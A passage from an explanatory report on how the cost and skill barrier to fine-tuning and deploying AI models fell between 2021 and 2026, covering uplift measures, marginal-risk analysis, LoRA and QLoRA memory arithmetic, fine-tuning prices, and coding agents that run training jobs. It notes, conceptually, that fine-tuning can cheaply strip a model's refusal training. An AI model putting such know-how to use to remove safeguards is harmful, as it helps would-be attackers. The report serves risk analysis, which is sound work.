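# How the skill barrier to fine-tuning and deploying AI models changed, and what it implies for misuse

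## What it takes to build a custom AI system, and how added risk is measured

A custom AI system is an AI model that someone has adapted for their own purpose, such as drafting legal documents or translating a language with few speakers. Almost everyone starts with a model that a large developer has already trained. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A few years ago, even adapting an existing model could take a research team and a cluster of expensive computers. By 2026, a rented service, or an AI agent following plain instructions, could do much of the work.

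Most people who benefit from easier fine-tuning and deployment have ordinary aims, but the change also helps people who want a model for fraud, hacking or worse. It is hard to say how much danger this adds, partly because people measure added risk against different baselines.

### From raw data to a working system

The kind of AI model that answers questions or writes code is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes an error. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal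 but is not specialised for a particular task.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of chosen data. In supervised fine-tuning, those data are examples of the output the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards or penalises the model's own outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Developers use such methods for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, so further training can weaken it.

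Fine-tuning data can also come from another model. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

Running the finished model, called inference, also takes chips, though far fewer. Users usually reach the model through other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing. An agent framework lets a model plan, use tools such as a web browser, and act over many steps. Someone who builds with one may never work with the model's weights directly.

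With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's machines. Customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. Some developers also sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads data and the developer does the training. The developer can monitor what customers do and cut them off.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list the consequences in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*: more people can access the model, customise it more freely and run it on their own hardware, while the developer cannot take it back and has little ability to monitor its use. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source, because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain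 in *Beyond the Binary*. This difference matters little for misuse, since the weights are what a person needs to change the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### What the barrier consists of

Even when a model is free to download, the hardware needed to run it can be too expensive for the person downloading it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, locally took at least eight high-end GPUs at about $25,000 each, or at least $200,000 before the cost of servers. A small model distilled from R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran on a personal computer.

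The barrier has five parts: skill, data, computing power, money, and permission to use the model. More of one can make up for less of another. Someone with money can rent computing power by the hour, and a well-designed interface makes up for missing skill, which Solaiman and colleagues say applies to malicious users as well as honest ones. A fine-tuning service supplies both the computers and the training code. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2023 OpenAI charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of training data to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The customer gives up privacy, because the company can inspect the data. The height of the barrier therefore depends on the easiest route still open to a particular person, and the price of any one part is a poor measure of it.

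"Skill" covers both knowing how to train and run models and knowing the field in which the harm would happen. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) separates the two, and adds organisation, infrastructure, money and time as attributes of a would-be attacker. A tool that writes training code makes up for ignorance of machine learning, but not for ignorance of a field such as chemistry.

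AI developers define "novice" loosely in their safety policies, so a finding about novices could refer to people with different levels of training. Zhang compared twelve of these policies. OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while G42's is a person with only introductory biology. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background.

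The skill required also depends on what the misuser wants from the model. Someone who wants persuasive scam emails may need only access to an unmodified model, since the request looks much like ordinary office work.

If a model refuses someone's requests, they have to remove its refusals. Chan and colleagues judged in 2023 that this was likely to be extremely cheap and to need no hard-to-find data. That makes sense because the knowledge is already in the model's weights, and only its tendency to refuse has to change.

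To give a model an ability it lacks, however, a misuser must find data that contain it, and Chan and colleagues were unsure how often that would be possible. In some fields the important know-how is tacit and nobody has written it down. Pretraining-data filtering relies on the same difficulty. A developer leaves dangerous material out of the original training data so that, if the filtering works, someone who removes the model's refusals still can't get useful dangerous information from it.

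### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, though definitions vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no people involved.

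Even with one definition there are two ways to state the result. If p₀ is the share of people who succeed without AI and p₁ the share who succeed with it, uplift as a difference is p₁ − p₀, and uplift as a ratio is p₁ ÷ p₀. Take two invented tasks:

| Invented task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 | 30 |
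| Moderately hard | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 200 |

AI makes people four times as likely to succeed at the very hard task and only 1.5 times as likely at the moderately hard one, yet it produces far more additional successes there. The ratio and the number of additional successes are both correct, but a reader who sees only one will get a lopsided picture. Zhang, for example, sums up a 2026 trial by saying that novices with AI were about four times as accurate, but leaves out how accurate novices were without it.

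The difference is usually the better guide for judging harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. But the difference doesn't account for how severe each harm is. If the very hard task is a mass poisoning and the other is a phishing email, 30 extra successes at the first are much worse than 200 at the second. The number of people who try also matters, and success rates don't measure it.

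Rare successes are also hard to measure, and the tasks that worry people most tend to resemble the very hard one. With 100 people in each group, about one would succeed at that task without AI and four with it, a gap that chance can easily produce. Chance is much less likely to produce a gap between 40 and 60 successes.

### The argument that cheaper fine-tuning adds danger

A 2023 argument by Alan Chan, Ben Bucknall, Herbie Bradley and David Krueger concerns small groups outside government that already want to do serious harm. Fine-tuning was getting cheaper at the time through methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small added set of numbers and leaves the model's own weights fixed. Their example is a chemical attack, though they wrote that models at the time did not seem helpful for one and that the argument applied more to the next generation.

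The price of fine-tuning doesn't affect what a group hopes to gain from an attack, so it can change the group's decision only by changing what the attack would cost.

Cheaper fine-tuning helps attackers. A fine-tuned model can coach them through tasks they don't know how to do, and asking a model is less likely to expose them than looking for a human expert. Lower costs directly help groups short of computing power. For groups short of expertise, the obstacles are code and data. Tutorials and free software have mostly removed the first, while the difficulty of getting data depends on the field.

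Cheaper fine-tuning might also help defenders, which would raise attackers' costs again. Chan and colleagues treat states as the main defenders and doubt it would help them much. To deter an attack, a state has to identify the attacker and punish them. Identifying attackers is hard mostly because states lack sensors in the right places, and a state that needs a model to process information can already afford one. Borders and jurisdictions make punishment difficult, and fine-tuning doesn't help with that.

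So the net cost of attacking falls. Suppose a group attacks when its expected benefit b exceeds its expected cost c. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers c by h because it helps the attacker, and raises c by d because it improves deterrence. If h is larger than d, every group moves closer to attacking, and those that were just short of the threshold now attack. This shows the direction of the effect but not its size. A small fall in cost matters a great deal if many groups are near the threshold, and has no immediate effect if none are. Chan and colleagues don't estimate how many are.

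They do answer the objection that cheap fine-tuning makes no lasting difference because better algorithms will soon let anyone pretrain a model. They assumed that training GPT-4 cost $100 million and that this cost halves every nine months. At that rate, it would still take about twelve years to reach $1,000, and that time is useful for building defences.

Another part of the argument is that people can share costs by spreading training across computers that many of them own, or by combining models they fine-tuned separately. More capable models would then appear outside the big companies, from developers who may be anonymous and can't afford thorough safety testing.

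Chan and colleagues treat risk as the product of three factors: hazard (how severe and how common the sources of harm are), exposure (how much people come into contact with them) and vulnerability (how badly people suffer when they do). They argue only that hazard goes up. If hazard doubled while better defences halved vulnerability, risk would stay the same. They allow for this, noting that cheap fine-tuning could speed up the search for software flaws and so reduce total damage even if attacks became more frequent.

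Wide access to fine-tuning also has benefits. Academic labs with little money need fine-tuning to study how models work and how to make them safer. Volunteers can adapt a model to a minority language that no company would support. If only governments and large corporations can shape capable models, they gain power over everyone else, and wide access could help people resist that.

The step about defenders is probably the weakest. It deals with deterrence by states, but much everyday defence consists of patching software, filtering email and taking down content, which cheaper models may help with.

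### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues first ask how much danger open models add to that already posed by closed models, web search and older software. They call this added danger marginal risk. An open model that repeats information already on Wikipedia about a pathogen adds little risk, however alarming the text looks on its own.

The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk open models add, estimates how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

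The researchers reached different conclusions in two worked cases. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws because attackers had long had other tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models.

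The judgement about software flaws was made in February 2024 and is now dated. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and said that criminal groups were using AI in their operations. They still couldn't say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The framework still works well enough, since analysts who follow it will expect both models and defences to change.

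The 2023 argument covers only some of these steps. It identifies a threat and discusses defence, but it doesn't establish how many attacks would happen anyway, or whether missing information is what holds attackers back. Kapoor and colleagues suspected that it isn't in biology. This is the main disagreement, and settling it requires evidence from each field.

One problem with marginal risk is that it depends on the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with a world without AI or with the models already on the market, and the second baseline changes with each release. If each new release makes some harm 10% more likely than the one before, every release looks acceptable next to its predecessor, but after ten of them the harm is about 2.6 times as likely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing open-weight releases with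 earlier ones a "slippery slope".

When OpenAI assessed its gpt-oss open-weight models, it gave extra weight to comparison with models already available, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Google DeepMind's safety framework lets small increases in risk relative to competitors count in favour of deployment, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked it down for that. A sensible remedy is to report added risk against both current models and no AI at all. Most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with any baseline, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

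### What different kinds of evidence can show

Records of prices, hardware and products show what a custom model cost at a given date and who could afford one. They are the firmest evidence that the barrier has fallen. They don't show who built one or whether it did its task well.

Tests on models can show that a safeguard fails or that a model has a dangerous ability, and other researchers can usually repeat them. They don't show whether a real person, with limited patience and perhaps no idea what to ask, could get the same result. A passed test also proves less than a failed one. Zhang quotes David Krueger, one of the four who made the 2023 argument, telling Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

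Trials with people measure uplift directly. Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without AI, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the AI. Each result covers one model, one set of participants and one task, and the model may be out of date by publication. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, warns that it is getting harder to keep AI out of the comparison group because search engines now build it into their results. Paid volunteers may try less hard than a committed attacker, or break the rules to win a bonus.

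Only observed misuse shows that someone with a real motive acted on it. But it seldom shows whether that person would have succeeded without AI, so it is weak evidence about uplift. It is also incomplete, because companies can see what happens on their own services, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it at home. Few reported cases could therefore mean that misuse is rare or that it goes undetected.

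## The record of costs: fine-tuning on ever cheaper hardware

For years, the main obstacle to fine-tuning a large model was the GPU's memory, which holds the numbers it works on. A good consumer card has about 24 gigabytes (GB), and many data-centre cards have 80. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model, needs several times as much memory as the weights alone.

The extra memory holds values that training needs in addition to the weights. For every weight, the training program computes a gradient, a number that gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's error. The usual algorithm, Adam, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to decide how much to change the weight. Training adds up many tiny changes that coarse rounding would erase, so programs usually store some of these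 values at higher precision than a finished model needs. A common setup uses 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each average, or 16 bytes per weight in all.

At 16 bytes per weight, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 GB of memory. A model with 70 billion needs 1,120 GB, which would fill fourteen 80 GB cards before any training examples were loaded. Other setups need less. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-weight model at more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives 1.2 terabytes for the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3, or about 7 bytes per weight. Even at that lowest rate, a large model needs far more memory than a home computer has.

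### Training a small addition

Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, suspected that the change a model undergoes in fine-tuning is much simpler than the model itself. A model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning adds to each matrix W a table of changes as large as W. LoRA leaves W fixed and builds the change out of two thin matrices, B and A:

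W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. BA has the same shape as W, but only r × (d + k) numbers need training. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so every row of the change is a multiple of that row. Each increase of 1 in rank allows one more pattern of this kind.

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adjusts all 16,777,216 of its numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many. This matrix size and rank are realistic, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses both as examples.

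B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W permanently, so the custom model runs no slower than the original, or keep B and A in a small separate file called an adapter.

The memory saving comes from the fixed weights, which no longer need gradients or running averages. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. The file saved for each custom version shrank from 350 GB to 35 megabytes (MB), so a hundred versions and the base model they shared took up about 354 GB instead of 35 terabytes. But fine-tuning still needed more memory than four 80 GB cards could provide. The method was public in 2021, but OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights.

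### Storing the weights in fewer bits

With LoRA, most of the remaining memory holds the fixed weights. At the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up the 350 GB given above. Quantization reduces this by rounding the weights.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the rounding is severe. Dettmers and colleagues reduced the error by splitting the weights into small blocks, each with its own scaling factor, and by placing the 16 values closer together near zero, where most weights lie. The program converts each weight back to 16 bits before using it in a calculation, so the method saves memory but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Training changes only the adapter, which stays at 16 bits.

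Earlier quantization methods had worked for running a model but failed in training. To test whether their 4-bit method worked in training, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned models of four sizes on two datasets and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The 4-bit versions averaged 53.1% and the 16-bit versions 53.0%, so rounding to 4 bits seems to have caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

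| What memory must hold | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes per weight | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Fixed weights at 16 bits, 2 bytes each | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Fixed weights at 4 bits, half a byte each | 3.5 GB | 35 GB |

The lower two rows understate memory use because they leave out the adapter, the scaling factors and the intermediate results that a GPU holds while it computes gradients. When Dettmers and colleagues measured a 7-billion-weight model, the 4-bit weights took up about 5 GB instead of 3.5. The adapter needed only 26 MB, but the gradients flowing into it took 567 MB for a single example. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them cut that to 18 MB. Longer texts and bigger batches increase the total. Still, the 65-billion-weight model that had needed more than 780 GB now fitted on one 48 GB card.

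### What people paid, 2023 to 2026

The first well-known cost figures date from March 2023. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started from LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-weight base model from Meta. They gave an OpenAI model 175 example instructions with answers, which people had written for an earlier project, and had it produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Full fine-tuning, without LoRA, then took three hours on eight 80 GB cards and cost less than $100. The resulting chatbot followed instructions, which the base model did poorly.

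Later that month, a group from several universities released a 13-billion-parameter chatbot. They trained it on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, using eight GPUs for a day. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost at about $300. The group cut the cost from about $1,000 by renting spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any moment.

QLoRA followed in May. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned their 65-billion-weight chatbot, Guanaco, in 24 hours on a single professional GPU, and a 33-billion-weight version in under 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer GPU. They didn't report the cost in dollars. In two months, the largest model that researchers could fine-tune on a small budget had grown fivefold. None of these researchers could have started without Meta's weights.

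By early 2025 the target had moved from chatbots to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had popularised the approach with o1 but hadn't published how it trained the model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 cards, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $35 even at $5 per GPU-hour.

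In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model at even lower cost. They combined LoRA with reinforcement learning on a model of only 1.5 billion weights, using two cards that rented for about $1 an hour each. Their best version cost $9, with $8 for training and $1 for testing. It solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, compared with 7 for the starting model. At the same hourly rate, the 24-hour QLoRA run of 2023 would have cost about $24.

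It had long been unclear how much quality people lost by choosing LoRA over full fine-tuning. In September 2025 Thinking Machines, a company founded partly to sell fine-tuning tools, published a careful comparison. *LoRA Without Regret* covers ranks from 1 to 512 on models from two families, with a separate search for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, provided the adapter covered all layers of the network. It did worse when only some of the matrices were adapted, an approach many people had copied from Hu and colleagues.

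LoRA also used about two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning. For a square matrix of N rows, full fine-tuning requires three calculations of N² multiplications each: computing the output, passing the gradient back to earlier layers, and computing the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA skips the third and adds only 6Nr multiplications for B and A. With N at 4,096 and r at 8, the total is 67% of that for full fine-tuning.

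In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the training supplies. Each attempt at a problem earns one score, worth about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million trainable numbers, far more than it needs to absorb that information. LoRA fell behind on datasets too large for the adapter to hold. Someone using LoRA therefore loses little when changing how a model behaves, but may lose a good deal when teaching it a large body of new material.

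Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this result, because its fine-tuning service, Tinker, trains only LoRA adapters. But Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, gives instructions for reproducing the result in its guide *LoRA Without Regret*. Beam, a GPU rental company that competes with Thinking Machines, also accepts the result. Its article *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's team got a correctly configured LoRA run to match full fine-tuning.

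Huynh's article also gives the clearest recent prices, as of July 2026. After a price increase on 17 July, training a model with 8 billion weights on Tinker cost $0.44 per million tokens. A run of 50 million tokens, perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 examples shown a few times each, cost $22 on that model and $330 on one with 397 billion weights. Someone with working code could do the smaller model's run for less than $5 by renting an 80 GB card from Beam at $1.30 an hour. That estimate assumes the card is never idle, and Huynh has a commercial interest in renting out cards.

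Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate rates for reading prompts, generating text and training, so training is only part of the cost of fine-tuning. The rate for generating text matters most in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate many attempts at each problem. The July increase raised the price of generated text by about 50% and of training by about 10% for most models. Fine-tuning costs can therefore rise, although renting cards has become cheaper over the longer run. Vicuna's undiscounted estimate implies roughly $5 an hour for the type of card that Beam rented out for $1.30 an hour three years later.

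A beginner may pay nothing. Huynh says new Tinker customers got $150 in credit, and one published tutorial used about $25 of it to fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model, including failed runs. Tinker also handles the memory requirements for its customers. When the service opened to everyone in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had added Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights. Fully fine-tuning a model that large would take about 16,000 GB of memory, or 200 cards with 80 GB each. On Tinker, many customers share one copy of the fixed weights, and each pays to train a small adapter.

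### What the money bought

Falling prices would matter little if the cheap models were bad, and in 2023 there was good reason to think they were worse than they looked. The evidence for Alpaca's quality was a blind comparison in which its own five student authors preferred it 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times. For Vicuna, GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, a test LMSYS itself called "fun and non-scientific".

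In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. In blind comparisons, raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

On exams covering factual questions, coding and general knowledge, however, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT answers didn't help. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters who didn't know the subject missed the errors.

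Guanaco's results fit this. GPT-4 rated the largest version at 99.3% of ChatGPT's level on the Vicuna questions, but Dettmers and colleagues found that the same chat training lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam from 63.4% to 62.2%.

Two other findings from Gudibande and colleagues get less attention but matter more for misuse. A larger base model improved results far more than extra imitation data did. Imitation also worked well when the goal was narrow. After training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, a model came close to ChatGPT on questions of that type. So even in 2023, someone who wanted a model for a single job could copy the relevant behaviour cheaply, though they couldn't get a general rival to ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars.

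With the reasoning models of 2025, the improvement from fine-tuning did show up on exams. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 examples prepared with its large model R1. The 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, close to R1's own 79.8%, according to the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds that these fine-tuned models outperformed the small models DeepSeek tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

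Other groups soon did the same with their own datasets. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys several, most of which used mathematics or coding problems with checked R1 solutions. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the s1 model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50%, and making it think for longer raised the score to 56.7%. o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 44.6%. The exam has only 30 problems, so s1 had a lead of fewer than four problems over o1-preview, but its gain over the starting model is harder to attribute to luck.

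This overturns the broadest reading of the 2023 paper, that cheap imitation transfers only style, but it fits the paper's details fairly well. The new student models started from much better base models and were trained for a narrow kind of task. They did less well outside that task. On a set of PhD-level science questions, s1 scored 59.6%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their model had already been exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that fine-tuning merely brought it out. Their own grading supports this, since it found only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked solutions correct. A model that improves by training on such material is probably learning a way of working more than facts. Thinking Machines gives another reason to credit the base model. It notes that Alibaba's models were already pretrained on data that improves their mathematics,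 and it used a Llama model for some of its experiments for that reason.

If this explanation is right, the cost of a custom model depends heavily on which open-weight models developers choose to release. Seven GPU-hours on LLaMA 13B would not have produced a model that beat o1-preview. When developers release stronger weights, the same small budget immediately buys a better model, even if GPU prices stay the same.

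### What the headline figures leave out

Most of the famous figures cover only a single successful training run. The other costs were usually disclosed too, but they are quoted less often than a figure like "$9".

| Project | Headline figure | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on GPT-3, 2021 | 350 GB of GPU memory | Any cost in dollars; access to weights OpenAI had not released |
| Alpaca 7B, March 2023 | Under $600 | About 82,000 GPU-hours to pretrain LLaMA 7B; any later runs |
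| Vicuna 13B, March 2023 | About $300 | About 135,000 GPU-hours to pretrain LLaMA 13B; the conversations, which cost the group nothing |
| QLoRA 65B, May 2023 | One card for 24 hours | Pretraining; more than 1,000 other models trained for the research |
| s1 32B, early 2025 | 7 GPU-hours | Pretraining; Gemini's solutions to 59,000 problems, from which the researchers chose 1,000; a comparison run of 394 GPU-hours |
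| Tina 1.5B, April 2025 | $9 | $517 of other experiments; a starting model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1 |
| LoRA Without Regret, 2025 | Two-thirds of the computation | Any cost in dollars; the many runs needed to find good settings |
| Tinker 8B, July 2026 | About $22 | Pretraining, data, testing and failed runs |

The base model is by far the largest cost these figures omit. Vicuna's fine-tuning ran on eight GPUs for a day, or 192 GPU-hours. Meta had trained the model LMSYS started from for about 135,000 GPU-hours, roughly 700 times as many. At Vicuna's discounted hourly rate, that training would have cost about $210,000, excluding Meta's failed attempts and salaries.

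Data can also cost more than training. Alpaca's examples cost up to five times as much as its training run. Much of s1's performance depended on which examples were selected. The model scored 50% on AIME 2024 when trained on the 1,000 chosen examples, but only 36.7% when trained on a random 1,000 from the same pool. To choose them, the researchers collected far more problems than they needed, then used three other models to grade and sort them.

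The imbalance can be greater with an expensive teacher. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, one of its flagship models in 2026. At that price, generating 1,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost $500. A single pass of training on those 10 million tokens would cost $4.40 at Tinker's rate for an 8-billion-weight model.

None of the figures includes staff time either. The people who did the fine-tuning were mostly machine-learning researchers, and a few days of their pay would exceed the price of the successful run in nearly every case. Computing costs also don't measure how much of that expertise a newcomer still needs.

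The headline figures are therefore far below what it cost to create these models. They are less misleading about what a would-be misuser has to pay, because that person doesn't have to reimburse Meta or Alibaba for pretraining or repeat the experiments that led to a published recipe. Muennighoff and colleagues released their data, code and weights, as did Wang and colleagues, so anyone who wants the $9 model can reproduce it for about $9 or download the weights for free.

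The headline figure doesn't cover everything needed to build a model that nobody has built before. The builder also has to find or generate examples, test whether the result works, and pay for the runs that fail. Wang and colleagues had good public datasets and borrowed most of their settings from earlier projects, but they still spent 58 times the headline figure on the whole study. The total was only $526 because the project was small. For a purpose with no public data, computing might still cost only hundreds of dollars, but finding usable examples could take months.

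## The record of skill: from writing training code to instructing an agent

In 2022, a person with a rented GPU and a free model still needed a program to do the training, and often needed the skill to write much of it. Since then, software libraries, online services and AI agents have each taken over part of the work.

The change is easier to see in one narrow task, such as getting a small model to do function calling. Function calling means turning a plain request into an exact command for another program. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model must output the name of a weather function and the city in the right format. A stray word or a misspelled name makes the command fail.

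### One job, four ways to do it

Until about 2022, people usually fine-tuned a model by writing training code. The program had to split each example into tokens, mark which tokens the model should learn to produce, compute the error and update the weights. The programmer also chose the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of examples per update and the number of passes through the data. If the model didn't fit on one graphics card, the programmer had to spread the work over several. Many mistakes don't stop such a program. For example, if the code marks the wrong part of each example as the answer, training finishes without an error message but produces a useless model.

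By 2023, open-source libraries supplied the training code, and most people could start by copying a script and changing the names of the model and dataset. Some of these libraries were older (Hugging Face's TRL dates from 2020), but the new open-weight models gave many more people a reason to use them. Users still had to find a suitable GPU, install compatible software versions and make sense of the errors. Even specialists were unsure about the settings. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, whose ULMFiT paper helped establish modern fine-tuning, as saying in October 2023, "I still don't know how to fine tune language models properly."

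Upload services removed the need to write training code or have the hardware to run it. OpenAI offered one for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, and *Fine-tuning now available for GPT-4o* (2024) announced the same for a stronger model. The customer prepared a text file with one example per line, uploaded it, chose a model and clicked a button. This required knowing what a good answer looked like, but not what a learning rate was. OpenAI's guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. Its sample file teaches function calling by pairing questions about the weather in various cities with the correct command for each. A sample record shows a job on a tiny file finishing in about 15 minutes.

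Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in 2025, requires more skill than an upload service. The company runs the GPUs, but the customer writes the training loop, the code that determines which examples to use, how to score the model's answers and when to update the adapter. This suits researchers who find an upload service too rigid. Someone who doesn't know what a training loop should do is better off with an upload service, even though Tinker is newer.

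In December 2025, the user's part in fine-tuning shrank to writing a sentence or two and approving the job. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes a package of instructions and scripts for coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run programs for a user. The package works with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In the main example, the user asks the agent to fine-tune a named 0.6-billion-weight model on a named public dataset. The agent checks the data, picks the cheapest suitable GPU, prepares the script and estimates that the job will take 20 minutes and cost 30 cents. Once the user approves, the agent submits the job to Hugging Face's machines and reports on progress when asked. If the GPU runs out of memory, the agent suggests a smaller batch or a bigger GPU.

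The agent also makes choices that used to require some reading, such as switching to LoRA for models above 3 billion weights. It also checks the format of the dataset, which Hugging Face calls the most common source of training failures. One training method, for example, requires two data columns named exactly "chosen" and "rejected". A beginner could spend an evening tracking down a misnamed column that the agent finds for a fraction of a cent.

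This was a product demonstration by a company that rents out GPUs, and it gives no success rate. Setting up the agent still requires a command line and an access token. The article first gives 70 billion weights as the maximum model size but later calls the service unsuitable above 7 billion, so the lower figure is safer to assume. The examples also start from prepared datasets.

Banaxi-Tech, a small group that builds tiny models, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write the code for a new model, start the training and monitor it. The new model beat one of the group's earlier ones. But the group had trained models before, and it gave the agent a design to follow.

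The division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Part of the job | Own code | Library recipe | Upload service | Tinker | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the training loop | Person | Library | Service | Person | Agent |
| Choosing the settings | Person | Recipe, adjusted by person | Service, by default | Person | Agent |
| Finding and running GPUs | Person | Person | Service | Service | Agent and service |
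| Formatting the data | Person | Person | Person | Person | Agent |
| Choosing the examples | Person | Person | Person | Person | Mostly person |
| Judging the result | Person | Person | Person | Person | Mostly person |

### How well agents do the whole job

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the entire job, including the search for data. Each agent received a small base model, a test to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no starter code or training examples. The four base models, from Alibaba, Google and Hugging Face, had between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Pairing them with seven tests made 28 combinations, and the researchers ran the leading agents three times on each.

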